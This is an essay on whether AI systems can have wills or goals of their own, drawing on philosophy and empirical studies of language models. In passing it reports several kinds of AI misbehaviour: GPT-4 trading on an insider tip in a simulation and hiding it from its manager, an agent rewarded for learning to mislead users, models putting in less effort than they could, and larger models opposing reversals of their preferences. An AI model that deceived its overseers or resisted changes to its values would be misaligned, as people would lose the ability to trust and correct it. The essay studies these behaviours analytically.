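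Spitenik can't provide evidence about any actual machine, because it has whatever abilities its author gives it. It can only help show what the three conditions would imply.

List calls his approach broadly consistent with Martela's but does not claim that current AI systems have free will. He rejects Martela's contrast between "functional" and "physical" free will because it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind. List thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, not at the level of physics. For the same reason, he would attribute free will to the whole AI system rather than to the computer that runs it, just as we attribute it to a person rather than to her brain.

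Many present systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. This gives these systems too much credit, since an animal can wake without instructions. His other example, a drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance, shows more initiative. He holds that free will comes in degrees, depending on how rich a system's goals, options and control are.

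*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List fails to separate functional autonomy from the kind of free will that supports responsibility. It proposes three levels: functional autonomy, robust free will and moral responsibility. It argues that no current AI system has robust free will, because none can revise its ultimate goals. It also warns of "algorithmic responsibility evasion", in which companies avoid blame by pointing to their products' agency.

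The charge of confusion is partly unfair. List explicitly separates free will from moral responsibility. He thinks responsibility also requires moral understanding, which he says most animals with free will lack. But he introduces free will as what judges look for before they hold someone responsible, so readers can easily confuse the two. The warning about blame is reasonable. Aalto University's announcement of Martela's study says moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, although it also quotes him as saying free will is not sufficient for responsibility.

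Even if the agent did choose, it wouldn't follow that responsibility shifts from the company to the agent. A shop that hires a careless driver can be answerable for his accident even though he chose to speed. A company's responsibility for what its agent does also doesn't prove that the agent made no choice.

### Too complex to explain otherwise?

If the three conditions are easy to meet, too many systems may count as having free will. We can describe even a chess computer or a thermostat as choosing whatever best serves its goals. List replies that we can also explain both without mentioning choice, and by some standards more simply. For example, we could describe the chess computer as a rule that assigns exactly one next position to each position. He thinks we should attribute free will only where treating the system as a choosing agent clearly explains it better.

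In a 2024 version of the paper, List asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as a choosing agent, while in the final version he asks for "good explanatory reasons" to do so. The difference matters for Voyager, because an agent's goals can help explain what it does without being the only possible explanation.

The reply is convincing for the thermostat but less so for the chess computer. Nobody can write down the next move for every possible position, so in practice the rule would have to be "play the move that scores best", and the program would have to compare options to follow it. List mentions this possibility in a footnote. McCarthy would probably have agreed, since he thought the program had a little free will because it compared options.

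List adds that if an AI system were so complex that other explanations were practically infeasible, we could treat it as we treat people. But what is feasible depends on who is explaining. McCarthy imagined Martians who could predict a chess program by following its electronics. Someone with less computing power could predict it by running the same program on another machine, while a human player might only be able to rule out the obviously disastrous moves. If free will depended on what we found too complicated, the program would have it for the player but not for the Martians, and a company could remove its agent's free will by publishing a clear explanation of how the agent works.

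List can avoid this result because he treats explanation as evidence, and the Martians would have less need of that evidence. Complexity alone is also poor evidence. A hurricane is too complex to follow molecule by molecule, but attributing desires to it does not improve forecasts.

What makes an explanation good depends partly on the system itself. Even the Martians would find that small changes in a chess computer's circuits often leave its move the same, while a change in how it scores positions can alter the move. Similarly, they would find that a thermostat's dial matters more than the exact arrangement of atoms in its strip. But only the chess computer has scores for moves that it rejected. If the Martians raised the score of the careless queen move from −100 to 5, the program would play it.

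## Can a goal given by a designer be the machine's own?

A chess program picks the move with the highest score, but a programmer decided how to score moves. Many people conclude that the program's aim is the programmer's. Norbert Wiener, one of the three originators of the feedback theory of purpose, and Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program, debated a version of this claim in *Science* in 1960.

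### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common claim that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. His main evidence was programs that learned to play checkers (draughts). A simple program scores moves using fixed weights for factors such as captured pieces and mobility. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games and works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were clearly better players than the people who had programmed them.

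Wiener worried that machines would work too fast for anyone to correct them. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. He advised people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In both examples, the purpose still comes from people, who have asked for the wrong thing.

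In his reply that September, Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", according to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from those by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

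Samuel's checkers program makes his slogan hard to accept literally. He reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program. He supplied the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without specifying how much weight each one should get or even whether it was good or bad. So nobody put in the final weights. But Samuel did supply the sense of direction, so his claim is more plausible if it means only that people supply the goal and the machine finds the means.

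It is less clear that designers give learning systems their goals. The developers of a language model choose texts, tasks and rewards rather than writing a goal into its parameters. A training procedure then finds parameters that perform well, and several different goals may be consistent with that performance. Suppose developers reward a meeting-booking agent whenever users say they are satisfied. The agent might come to aim at arranging meetings that suit everyone, or at writing messages that make people think the meetings suit everyone. The rewards could produce either goal, though the developers wanted only the first.

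Rehak agrees with Samuel that the "intentions" of AI systems come from outside, and attributes surprising results to design decisions, randomness or error. These may be the causes, but an aim that arose through an error could still be an aim. It would not automatically be the machine's own, because a goal that nobody intended could be as foreign to the machine as one that somebody intended.

In 1952 Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines came from our own stupidities and shortcomings, not from "an independent will". Samuel (1981), who had not changed his mind, commented on that paper and thought its conclusion still held even though computers had become far more complex. He called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified.

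### Goals from outside

Samuel's view suggests an argument that does not depend on how machines learn:

1. If something has a goal only because of causes outside it, the goal is not its own.
2. All of a machine's goals come from outside, through its programmers, its training or its users.
3. So none of a machine's goals are its own.

The argument seems strongest for goals given in a prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* discusses an experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play an investment manager in a simulated stock market. The model received an insider tip, traded on it and then hid this from its fictional manager. The prompt did not tell it to lie, but it supplied the role and the pressure to perform. Changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. The paper compares such a model to a person who reads out a misleading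 script that someone else wrote. Similarly, an actor who plays Iago schemes against Othello without wanting to ruin him.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* distinguishes between goals that come from training and goals that originate independently within the model. But a goal that comes from training differs from an actor's script, because the actor has a life apart from the script, while a model without its training is only a program with random parameters. If only goals independent of training counted as the model's own, the model would have to get them from almost nothing.

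People would fail the same test. We get hunger and fear from evolution, and many of our other motives from our upbringing. A woman may love the violin only because her father taught her to play, but she does love it. If the first premise of the argument were true, nobody would have goals of their own. Samuel presumably would not have accepted that, since he thought people, unlike machines, have a will.

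One possible reply is that a designer has plans and evolution does not, so a bird is unlike Aquinas's arrow, which an archer aimed. But parents often have plans for their children too. Suppose a couple raise their daughter to take over the farm, and at forty she knows every field and turns down a better-paid job in town. Farming is her own goal, even though her parents planned it for her.

She may differ from the agent in having other wishes against which to judge the farm. Wiener remarked that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters instead of obeying them. A slave's tasks came from his master, but he could resent them because he wanted other things. It is unclear whether an agent that books meetings wants anything apart from its task.

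### Kane's demand for ultimate responsibility

Robert Kane, who rejects compatibilism, argues in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) that if the farmer's character and motives fully explain her choice, she is ultimately responsible for it only if she is also partly responsible for having them. She could be responsible for them through earlier choices, but then the same question arises about those choices.

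Kane stops the regress with what he calls self-forming actions, which the past does not determine. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to her meeting. Kane supposes that this conflict leaves it physically open which effort will succeed. Whichever one does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she had. By making such choices over the years, she helps form her own character.

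People may sometimes make choices that meet this condition, but a program on a fully deterministic computer could not. Adding a physical source of randomness would not be enough for Kane, because he requires the randomness to come from a struggle between two things the agent wants.

Critics reply that if everything about the businesswoman is the same until one effort succeeds, it seems to be luck that she helps instead of walking on. List adds that judges do not ask whether a defendant controlled the whole process that formed his character. This is a good point against anyone who demands total control, but Kane requires only some.

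Kane's condition is about responsibility, which may require more than having goals of one's own. A three-year-old who insists on the red cup has done little to form her character, but her wish for the cup still seems to be her own.

### Designed and manipulated people

Other philosophers have tested ownership with stories about people whose values someone else installed. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard at philosophy because of values she developed over many years. Beth has other interests until her dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give her values like Ann's overnight. On reflection, Beth approves of her new values. Mele thinks she is still not autonomous in holding them, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mental life.

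In a later case, Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom in a deterministic universe. She does this because she has worked out that the egg will become a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, thinks carefully and performs the act because he judges it best. Anyone who denies that Ernie acts freely has to explain how he differs from other people in a deterministic universe, because the causes of their fertilised eggs also settled what those people would do. Mele is undecided about whether compatibilism is true, and he does not claim that this case refutes it.

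Derk Pereboom, in *Living without Free Will* (2001), connects manipulation to ordinary life through four cases. In each, a man called Plum kills a woman after reasoning selfishly but coherently:

1. Neuroscientists directly produce his reasoning from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
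4. He grew up normally, but in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either.

Compatibilists reply in two ways. Some look for an important difference between the cases. If scientists produce every step of Plum's reasoning, for instance, he may not be reasoning at all, any more than the spider on the boy's strings is walking. Michael McKenna defends a bolder reply. If Plum has everything that compatibilists require, including the ability to respond to reasons, he may be as responsible as anyone else, even if scientists designed him. Someone who starts with the fourth case, confident that ordinary people are responsible, can reverse Pereboom's argument and conclude that Plum is responsible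 in the earlier cases too.

The bolder reply is more convincing for the second case than for the first. We may blame the neuroscientists for programming Plum and still think he wanted the woman dead. Pereboom's argument is about whether Plum deserves blame, and Plum can have an aim of his own without deserving blame for it.

A language model is more like Ernie than Beth. The brainwashers overrode values Beth already had, while a new model has no values for its first training to override. Its developers also foresee far less than Diana, who knew exactly what Ernie would do. If Ernie's goals are his own, design alone cannot prevent a machine's goals from being its own. Retraining a finished model would be more like what happened to Beth, if the model had values in the first place.

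### Frankfurt's wanton

Frankfurt looked at how a person's current desires fit together rather than where they came from. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he identified a person's will with the desire that actually moves him to act. People also have desires about their desires, which Frankfurt called second-order desires. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

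Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. The other addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he does not care which wins. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", and puts very young children and all non-human animals in the same group.

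Frankfurt allows that a wanton may deliberate skilfully about how to get what he wants, without asking whether he wants to be moved by that desire. The meeting-booking agent might be such a wanton. It can find a clever way round a full calendar, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it cares whether it is an agent that books meetings or one that cancels them. A blue tit building her first nest would also be a wanton, if Frankfurt is right about animals.

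Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. If a man can be indifferent to which of his first-order desires wins, he can also be indifferent to his second-order desires, and adding a third level only postpones the problem. Watson thought a person's values, meaning his judgements about what is worth doing, were a better guide to where he stands. Frankfurt answered that someone can commit himself decisively to a desire, so that no further question arises for him.

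Frankfurt also held that it does not matter how a person came to identify with a desire. Many people find it hard to accept that Beth's new values would therefore be her own as soon as she approved of them. But a person's history and the present structure of their desires could both matter. Beth's new colleagues have reason to treat her devotion to philosophy as real, even though her old friends have reason to object to what the dean did.

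### Can training produce endorsement?

Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, tries to give it values that it will endorse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude, and lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways, and reports that Claude uses the principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) adds that Anthropic uses the document to create artificial training data and to rank responses.

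As part of training, Anthropic has Claude criticise its own first drafts, which looks a little like having a desire about a desire. The finished model may simply give the improved kind of answer straight away, but that alone would not make it a wanton, a being that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. A man who has trained himself out of losing his temper may no longer feel any anger to overrule, but he would mind if it came back. It is harder to say whether Claude would mind, in any sense, if an old tendency returned.

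Anthropic gave four of its models the full constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document, what it would change and which provision was weakest. This account comes from a third-party web page, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, which summarises the experiment from the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview said yes in its first sentence every time. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed the document consistently, but only after working through tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 12 of its 25 responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 25. One response described the values as ones that "feel like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing".

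Training a model on a document and then asking whether it agrees with the document is circular. For Frankfurt, the circularity would not matter if the endorsement were real. When parents ask their grown children whether they still believe what they learned at home, the children may sincerely say yes. The different rates suggest that building a Claude model does not guarantee that it will explicitly endorse the document, though we cannot tell from them whether Haiku disagreed, hedged or had less training on it.

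The greater difficulty is that Frankfurt requires a second-order volition, and saying that one endorses a value is not enough. Suppose a user shows Claude a bad poem, and Claude has one tendency to please him and another to be honest. To have a second-order volition, Claude would need a further state that favours being moved by honesty and affects the outcome when the two tendencies conflict. A model could praise the constitution in every conversation without having such a state. If Claude did have one, Anthropic's having put it there would no more show that the value wasn't Claude's than the farmer's upbringing shows that she doesn't love her farm.

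### Must a system maintain itself?

Some things are good or bad for the blue tit, even though she does not, as far as anyone knows, endorse anything. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde treat this as central to agency. They hold that an agent keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, is the source of some of its interactions with them, and regulates those interactions by norms that arise from its own need to maintain itself.

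A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets these conditions. If it swims the wrong way for too long, it dies, so it can do badly by a standard that nobody set for it. A thermostat that lets the room get cold has failed only by our standard, because it lasts just as well in a cold room. This difference in how they can fail explains what separates the two better than the origin of their parts does.

Keith Farnsworth reaches a similar conclusion in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017). List quotes his view that the main obstacle to free will in present robots is "their lack of being a Kantian whole". The term refers to Immanuel Kant's idea that the parts of an organism exist by means of one another and for the sake of the whole. The heart, for example, supplies the lungs with blood, and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen.

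A meeting-booking agent does not meet this standard. If it fails to find a free hour, its parameters do not change and nothing else happens to it. Its success matters to other people, who pay for its electricity and replace its broken parts.

However, people have many goals that do nothing to maintain the people who hold them. A hunger striker may pursue a political aim until he dies, and the aim is plainly his. Even nest-building fits the theory awkwardly, because a nest protects eggs and chicks, while building it uses the mother's time and energy. A defender could answer that the nest maintains her family line, but that explains the goal by natural selection rather than by the bird's self-maintenance. Another answer is that habits and ways of life can also sustain themselves and so create norms. That accounts for the hunger striker better, but a machine could have self-sustaining patterns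 of activity too.

Engineers might also build a robot that had to find its own energy and continually rebuild its parts. Anyone who accepts the biological view would then have reason to grant the robot norms of its own, even though its designers had planned everything. A hospital patient whose heart and lungs no longer work may need machines and nurses to keep her alive, but her wish to see her grandson is still hers. Self-maintenance may be how goals first arose in nature, but her case suggests that someone can have a goal without it.

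### Borrowed meaning

Even if a designer can give a machine a goal, the state that represents the goal may mean something only to people. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Keshet (2026) explains the idea in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* by comparing a thought with a thermometer reading. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, while a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has only malfunctioned, because its reading means something only to the people who use it.

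Meaning derived from someone else's intentions can still be real meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false, and links this to the intentions behind the model's design. A road sign that points the wrong way is also false, though it has no beliefs. So even if an agent's sentence about Thursday is true, that doesn't show that the agent means anything by it.

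Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments. Someone who means to keep a promise understands what she has committed to, can recognise when she has failed, and can own up to it. Keshet thinks this requires states that have meaning for the agent itself and an ability to regard actions as its own. He holds that language models have neither and therefore lack the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.

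Keshet is right that drawing a word at random is not choosing it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* points out that always taking the highest-scoring word adds no choice either, since it applies a fixed rule. But both points concern only the last step, when a word is selected. If the agent chooses Thursday at all, it does so in the earlier calculation that makes "Thursday" more probable than "Tuesday". Keshet extends his argument to models that write out several solutions and pick the most common one, because counting answers is not weighing reasons. He is right about the counting, but he would need a separate argument about the reasoning that produced each answer.

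His account of training leaves out an important later stage that uses reward, in which models learn partly from the effects of their own outputs. He describes models that learn to predict human text and do not sample from their own outputs until training is over, which is a fair description only of pretraining.

This also bears on Keshet's argument, taken from Stevan Harnad, that symbols have no meaning for a system that defines them only through other symbols, just as someone who knows no Chinese could not learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone. Keshet adds that models which also process images often neglect the images in favour of text. That suggests their connection to the world is weak, not that they have none. An agent that sends Maria an invitation and then reads her refusal has at least some connection to her.

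Dennett rejected the sharp contrast between original and derived intentionality. He imagined someone who wants to sleep in a capsule for centuries and builds a robot to protect the capsule. Since the builder cannot foresee every danger, the robot has to find energy, avoid rivals and make its own plans. If its aims are only derived because it exists to protect the sleeper, Dennett argued, then ours are derived too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. He thought this would not make our aims any less real.

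Keshet could answer that he cares whether a state has meaning for the system now, whatever its origin. But he accepts that intrinsic meaning might have a physical basis, so describing a model as a statistical mechanism cannot show whether its states have such meaning. An exact description of the brain might also leave out meaning. If a woman leaves a note that says "buy milk", and her husband reads it and goes to the shop, the note has only the meaning she gave it, but his intention to buy milk is his own, even though he got it from the note. A prompt is like the note. Keshet thinks that everything inside the model is too, but he gives no test for telling whether a state inside the model is like the note or like the husband's intention.

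### Acting only when prompted

The husband might have gone out for milk without being asked, but many AI systems do nothing until somebody gives them a task. List quotes Sven Nyholm, who argued in 2018 that we should not see such machines as acting on their own. Nyholm sees them as partners in "human–robot collaborations", in which people start, supervise and manage what the machine does. A self-driving car, for example, stays where it is until someone gives it a destination.

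List replies with his comparison to hibernating animals and adds that engineers could design a robotic pet to act spontaneously while pursuing a long-term goal such as companionship.

Waiting for a prompt seems to be weak evidence against having a goal. A lifeboat crew waits for a call, but once they are at sea, the rescue is their aim as well as the caller's. Nyholm's point about management is stronger. The crew have their own reasons for wanting to save people, and they would keep those reasons under a new manager. A user can reverse an agent's task by editing a sentence, and the agent will usually pursue the new task just as diligently. If it has any lasting aim, it may be to do what users ask.

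List compares AI systems with corporations, which also get their first goals from other people. He quotes Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act freely, from motives and reasons of their own, and rejects the view that they are puppets. A charity can still pursue its founder's purpose a century after her death, which supports the idea that a goal can pass from the person who set it to a different agent. But the charity's trustees can also decide that this purpose no longer makes sense and adopt another, using wishes and judgements they brought with them. A language model has no such people inside it, so any reason to revise its purpose would have to come from its training, its input or what it had learned from its own actions.

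## What behaviour would show that a machine has a will?

Even if a designer can give a machine a goal of its own, someone still has to find out whether a particular machine has one. Blind striving is easy to observe, since anything that tends towards an end shows it. The other three senses of "will" each predict something that a simple mechanism would not do:

- A system that acts from a represented goal stops working for an outcome once the outcome loses its value. It doesn't first have to try the work again and find that it no longer pays.
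- A system that chooses for reasons has preferences that fit together. It changes its choice when a relevant fact changes, but not when somebody rewords the question.
- A system that governs its own motives takes steps against a tendency it doesn't want to have, as people do when they put the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom.

A thermostat does none of these. If the owners move out, it goes on heating the empty house.

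### Making an outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation, the method psychologists use on rats, tests the first prediction. Schulz, a researcher in Tübingen, and his colleague Scheuber describe a version for machines: Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, wanted to know whether compulsive behaviour comes from poor knowledge of outcomes or from overly strong habits. Their design also suits the question of represented goals. For a language-model agent, it could go like this:

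1. Train the agent by reward in a simple game. One command produces blue tokens and another produces red tokens, and the agent can exchange both for points. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer, then stop adjusting their parameters.
2. Take both commands away and make red tokens worthless, either by telling the agent or by letting it try to exchange some and get nothing.
3. Give the commands back but hide what they produce. Count how often the agent uses each.
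4. Do the same with other copies, but make the blue tokens worthless instead.

Suppose the agent used each command half the time during training. If it now uses the red command only 10% of the time, and the copies in step 4 avoid the blue command instead, it has combined what it learned in training with what it later learned about the tokens, as the rats did with their pellets. If it still uses the red command half the time, it may have formed a habit, which should be more likely in the copy trained for longer.

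Experimenters can copy a trained agent exactly and run the last step of this test hundreds of times. This is a great advantage over the test on rats, because every rat has a slightly different past.

However, a language model has read a great deal about what sensible people do with worthless things. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a control called a "told copy", which is the agent as it was before training, given a description of the training instead of going through it. If the told copy avoids red tokens too, the trained agent's behaviour no longer shows that training gave it anything a description could not. The told copy might still be acting from a represented goal, but the representation could be the sentences in its input, which somebody else wrote.

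Schulz and Scheuber did not run this test, and nobody appears to have published results from such a test on a language-model agent. They ran a related experiment on pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. So training can leave a lasting trace of whether actions made a difference, although such a trace is much less than knowledge of what each action brings about.

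*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a test that comes close to devaluation. It gives agents many tools that do the same job and changes without warning which of them work, to find out whether an agent keeps using a favourite tool after it stops working. This resembles a test for habit, but every failure shows the agent that the tool is broken, and a devaluation test has to withhold that kind of information.

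*CogBench* (2024) uses a treasure hunt in two steps. Each first choice usually leads to one place, but 30% of the time it leads to another. After finding treasure in the less likely place, a player who merely repeats successful choices will make the same first choice again, while a player who plans will switch to the choice that usually leads there. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, showed signs of such planning in a choice task presented as text.

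Passing a devaluation test would not prove that an agent plans. The program that could enter a corridor leading to a chest might have stored the prediction "corridor, then chest" without being able to work out the route. If it learned that the chest was empty, it would stop entering the corridor, just as a planner would. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that the early devaluation studies changed only the value of outcomes, so such stored predictions could explain their results. To detect planning, an experimenter would have to move the chest instead of emptying it. But a stored prediction of the chest already represents the chest, so it may be enough for the program to have a represented goal.

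### Doing less than one can

A system could represent a goal and make little effort to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured effort separately from skill. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

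Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, and the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm if it takes care. If it builds 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over the random average out of a possible 2 cm, so it scores 0.75. A model that measures badly but does its best scores 1, even if its tower is lower. This is the main difference from MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which rises with skill as well as effort.

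All the tasks use three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Measuring a block gives a reading that is typically wrong by several per cent, and the models know that they can measure again. There are four tasks:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
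- Plan and execute: work out the two towers and build them, while a fifth of the actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- Combined: do the same without being given the heights.

Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could achieve by testing its skills one at a time, then simulating 10,000 attempts by a model that used those skills fully. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

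No model was clearly fully goal-directed on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but several models used their full abilities on the cognitive-effort task. The models usually fell short by measuring carelessly. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor tower.

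The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so effort seems to be a fairly stable trait. It was not the same as skill, since GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to order but did no better than the others when it also had to plan them. In a further test, the tower fell once it reached a certain height, and models that had scored higher were generally more willing to rebuild it, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

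These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their ranking is weak evidence about present agents. Even in newer models, a high score is poor evidence of a will. A thermostat always does everything it can to keep the room at 20 degrees, so it would presumably get full marks.

A low score is more interesting because it raises the question of why the model did less than it could. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring. A model that measures once might then be balancing the aim of measuring well against the aim of finishing quickly. Or it might have no aim concerning the tower and be continuing the text in the way its training made probable.

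### Preferences that fit together

If a traveller prefers the train to the bus, the bus to walking, and walking to the train, her preferences form a cycle, and it is hard to see what reasons she could be choosing for. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome it would prefer. They asked most questions ten times, with the options in both orders.

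Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets, and smaller models produced them more often.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a single scale of value, known as a utility function, could account for the answers. They gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

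P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the average value is 1 for the parrot and 0.4 for the property rights, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 80% of the time. The larger the model, the better such a scale predicted its answers.

This shows order, but not yet choice. A pair of kitchen scales never produces a cycle either, since if the flour outweighs the sugar and the sugar outweighs the salt, the flour outweighs the salt. For preferences to be reasons, they have to guide what the system does. Two further results in *Utility Engineering* are better evidence of that:

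- When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest ones named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.
- Larger models also tended to value a situation according to where it would probably lead, such as valuing hard work because it makes promotion likelier. This pattern broke down when the descriptions gave unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely.

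The first result links one kind of answer to another rather than to action, because no model actually had to save anything. A stricter test would give an agent a budget and real tasks, then check whether it spent more on what it claimed to prefer.

### How much wording matters

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the preferences depended on how they asked. They translated the questions from English into six other languages, added spelling mistakes, renamed the options and inserted long software records before the question. The rankings that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave hardly changed.

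The order of the options mattered more. When a choice was close, GPT-4o often picked whichever option was labelled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that as an answer. When they averaged the answers over both orders, so that always picking "A" counted as an even split, the scale of value fitted the answers better.

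Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found larger effects. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, sometimes reversing the order of the possible answers and sometimes asking for a number instead of the full wording. All five models changed some of their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the typical difference between the human averages for fifteen countries.

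Khan and colleagues also repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' work, but let the model answer that it was indifferent. They did not reproduce the main findings. Some of the original preferences may therefore have existed only because the model had to express a preference.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Mazeika and colleagues averaged out the effect that Khan and colleagues measured. Answers that vary from one trial to the next can still be right on average, but an agent usually acts on a single answer. If it offers Thursday because Thursday came first in the list, it doesn't help that it would have had no preference on average over all possible lists.

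Consistency may also depend on what a model is asked for. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable scale in dollars could reproduce models' numerical judgements, and finds that it could not. But the models were judging on behalf of a person whose tastes they had read about, so this is evidence about their reliability as advisers more than about any preferences of their own.

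Changing an agent's goal halfway through a task can leave a trace of the old one. *Technical Report* (2025) tested this with agents that managed investments, where the competing aims included making profits and cutting emissions. After a switch of goals, agents that no longer stated the correct goal almost always described a mixture of the two, such as a balanced portfolio. A person who changes jobs may also keep some of the old job's priorities, but the agents' old instructions and record of earlier trades may have remained in their input. A program that continues a text containing both goals would be expected to describe a mixture.

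### Preferences about preferences

Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing the most demanding sense of "will". If a model preferred *x* to *y*, they asked it about a future in which it preferred *y* to *x* and measured how much it valued that future. Larger models were more opposed to such reversals, especially when the original preference was strong.

This looks like a desire about a desire. But Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. It also doesn't show self-government. Someone who loves opera may never have asked whether she ought to love it, and still dislike the thought of losing interest in it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is different because he opposes a desire he already has.

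A behavioural test would need a similar conflict. Suppose the meeting-booking agent tends to accept the first free hour without checking time zones, and it reads a record of the mix-ups this has caused. It can also write notes in a file that it will read tomorrow. An agent that governed its motives might, unprompted, write itself a rule against the tendency, follow the rule even when tempted to take the first free hour, and drop the rule if it did more harm than good. If it wrote the rule only when a user asked for one, it would be governing its motives on the user's behalf.

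### Agents without a task

One way to remove the user's aims is to give an agent nothing to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agents could store notes and send messages to an operator, who replied but did not start conversations. After each cycle, the software restarted the agent with its own last output.

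None of the agents was idle. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Set itself a project and carried it out | 7 | GPT-5 and o3 every time, Grok 4 once |
| Ran experiments on its own thinking | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 twice, Gemini 2.5 Pro once, Grok 4 once |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, Claude Sonnet 4 once, Grok 4 once |

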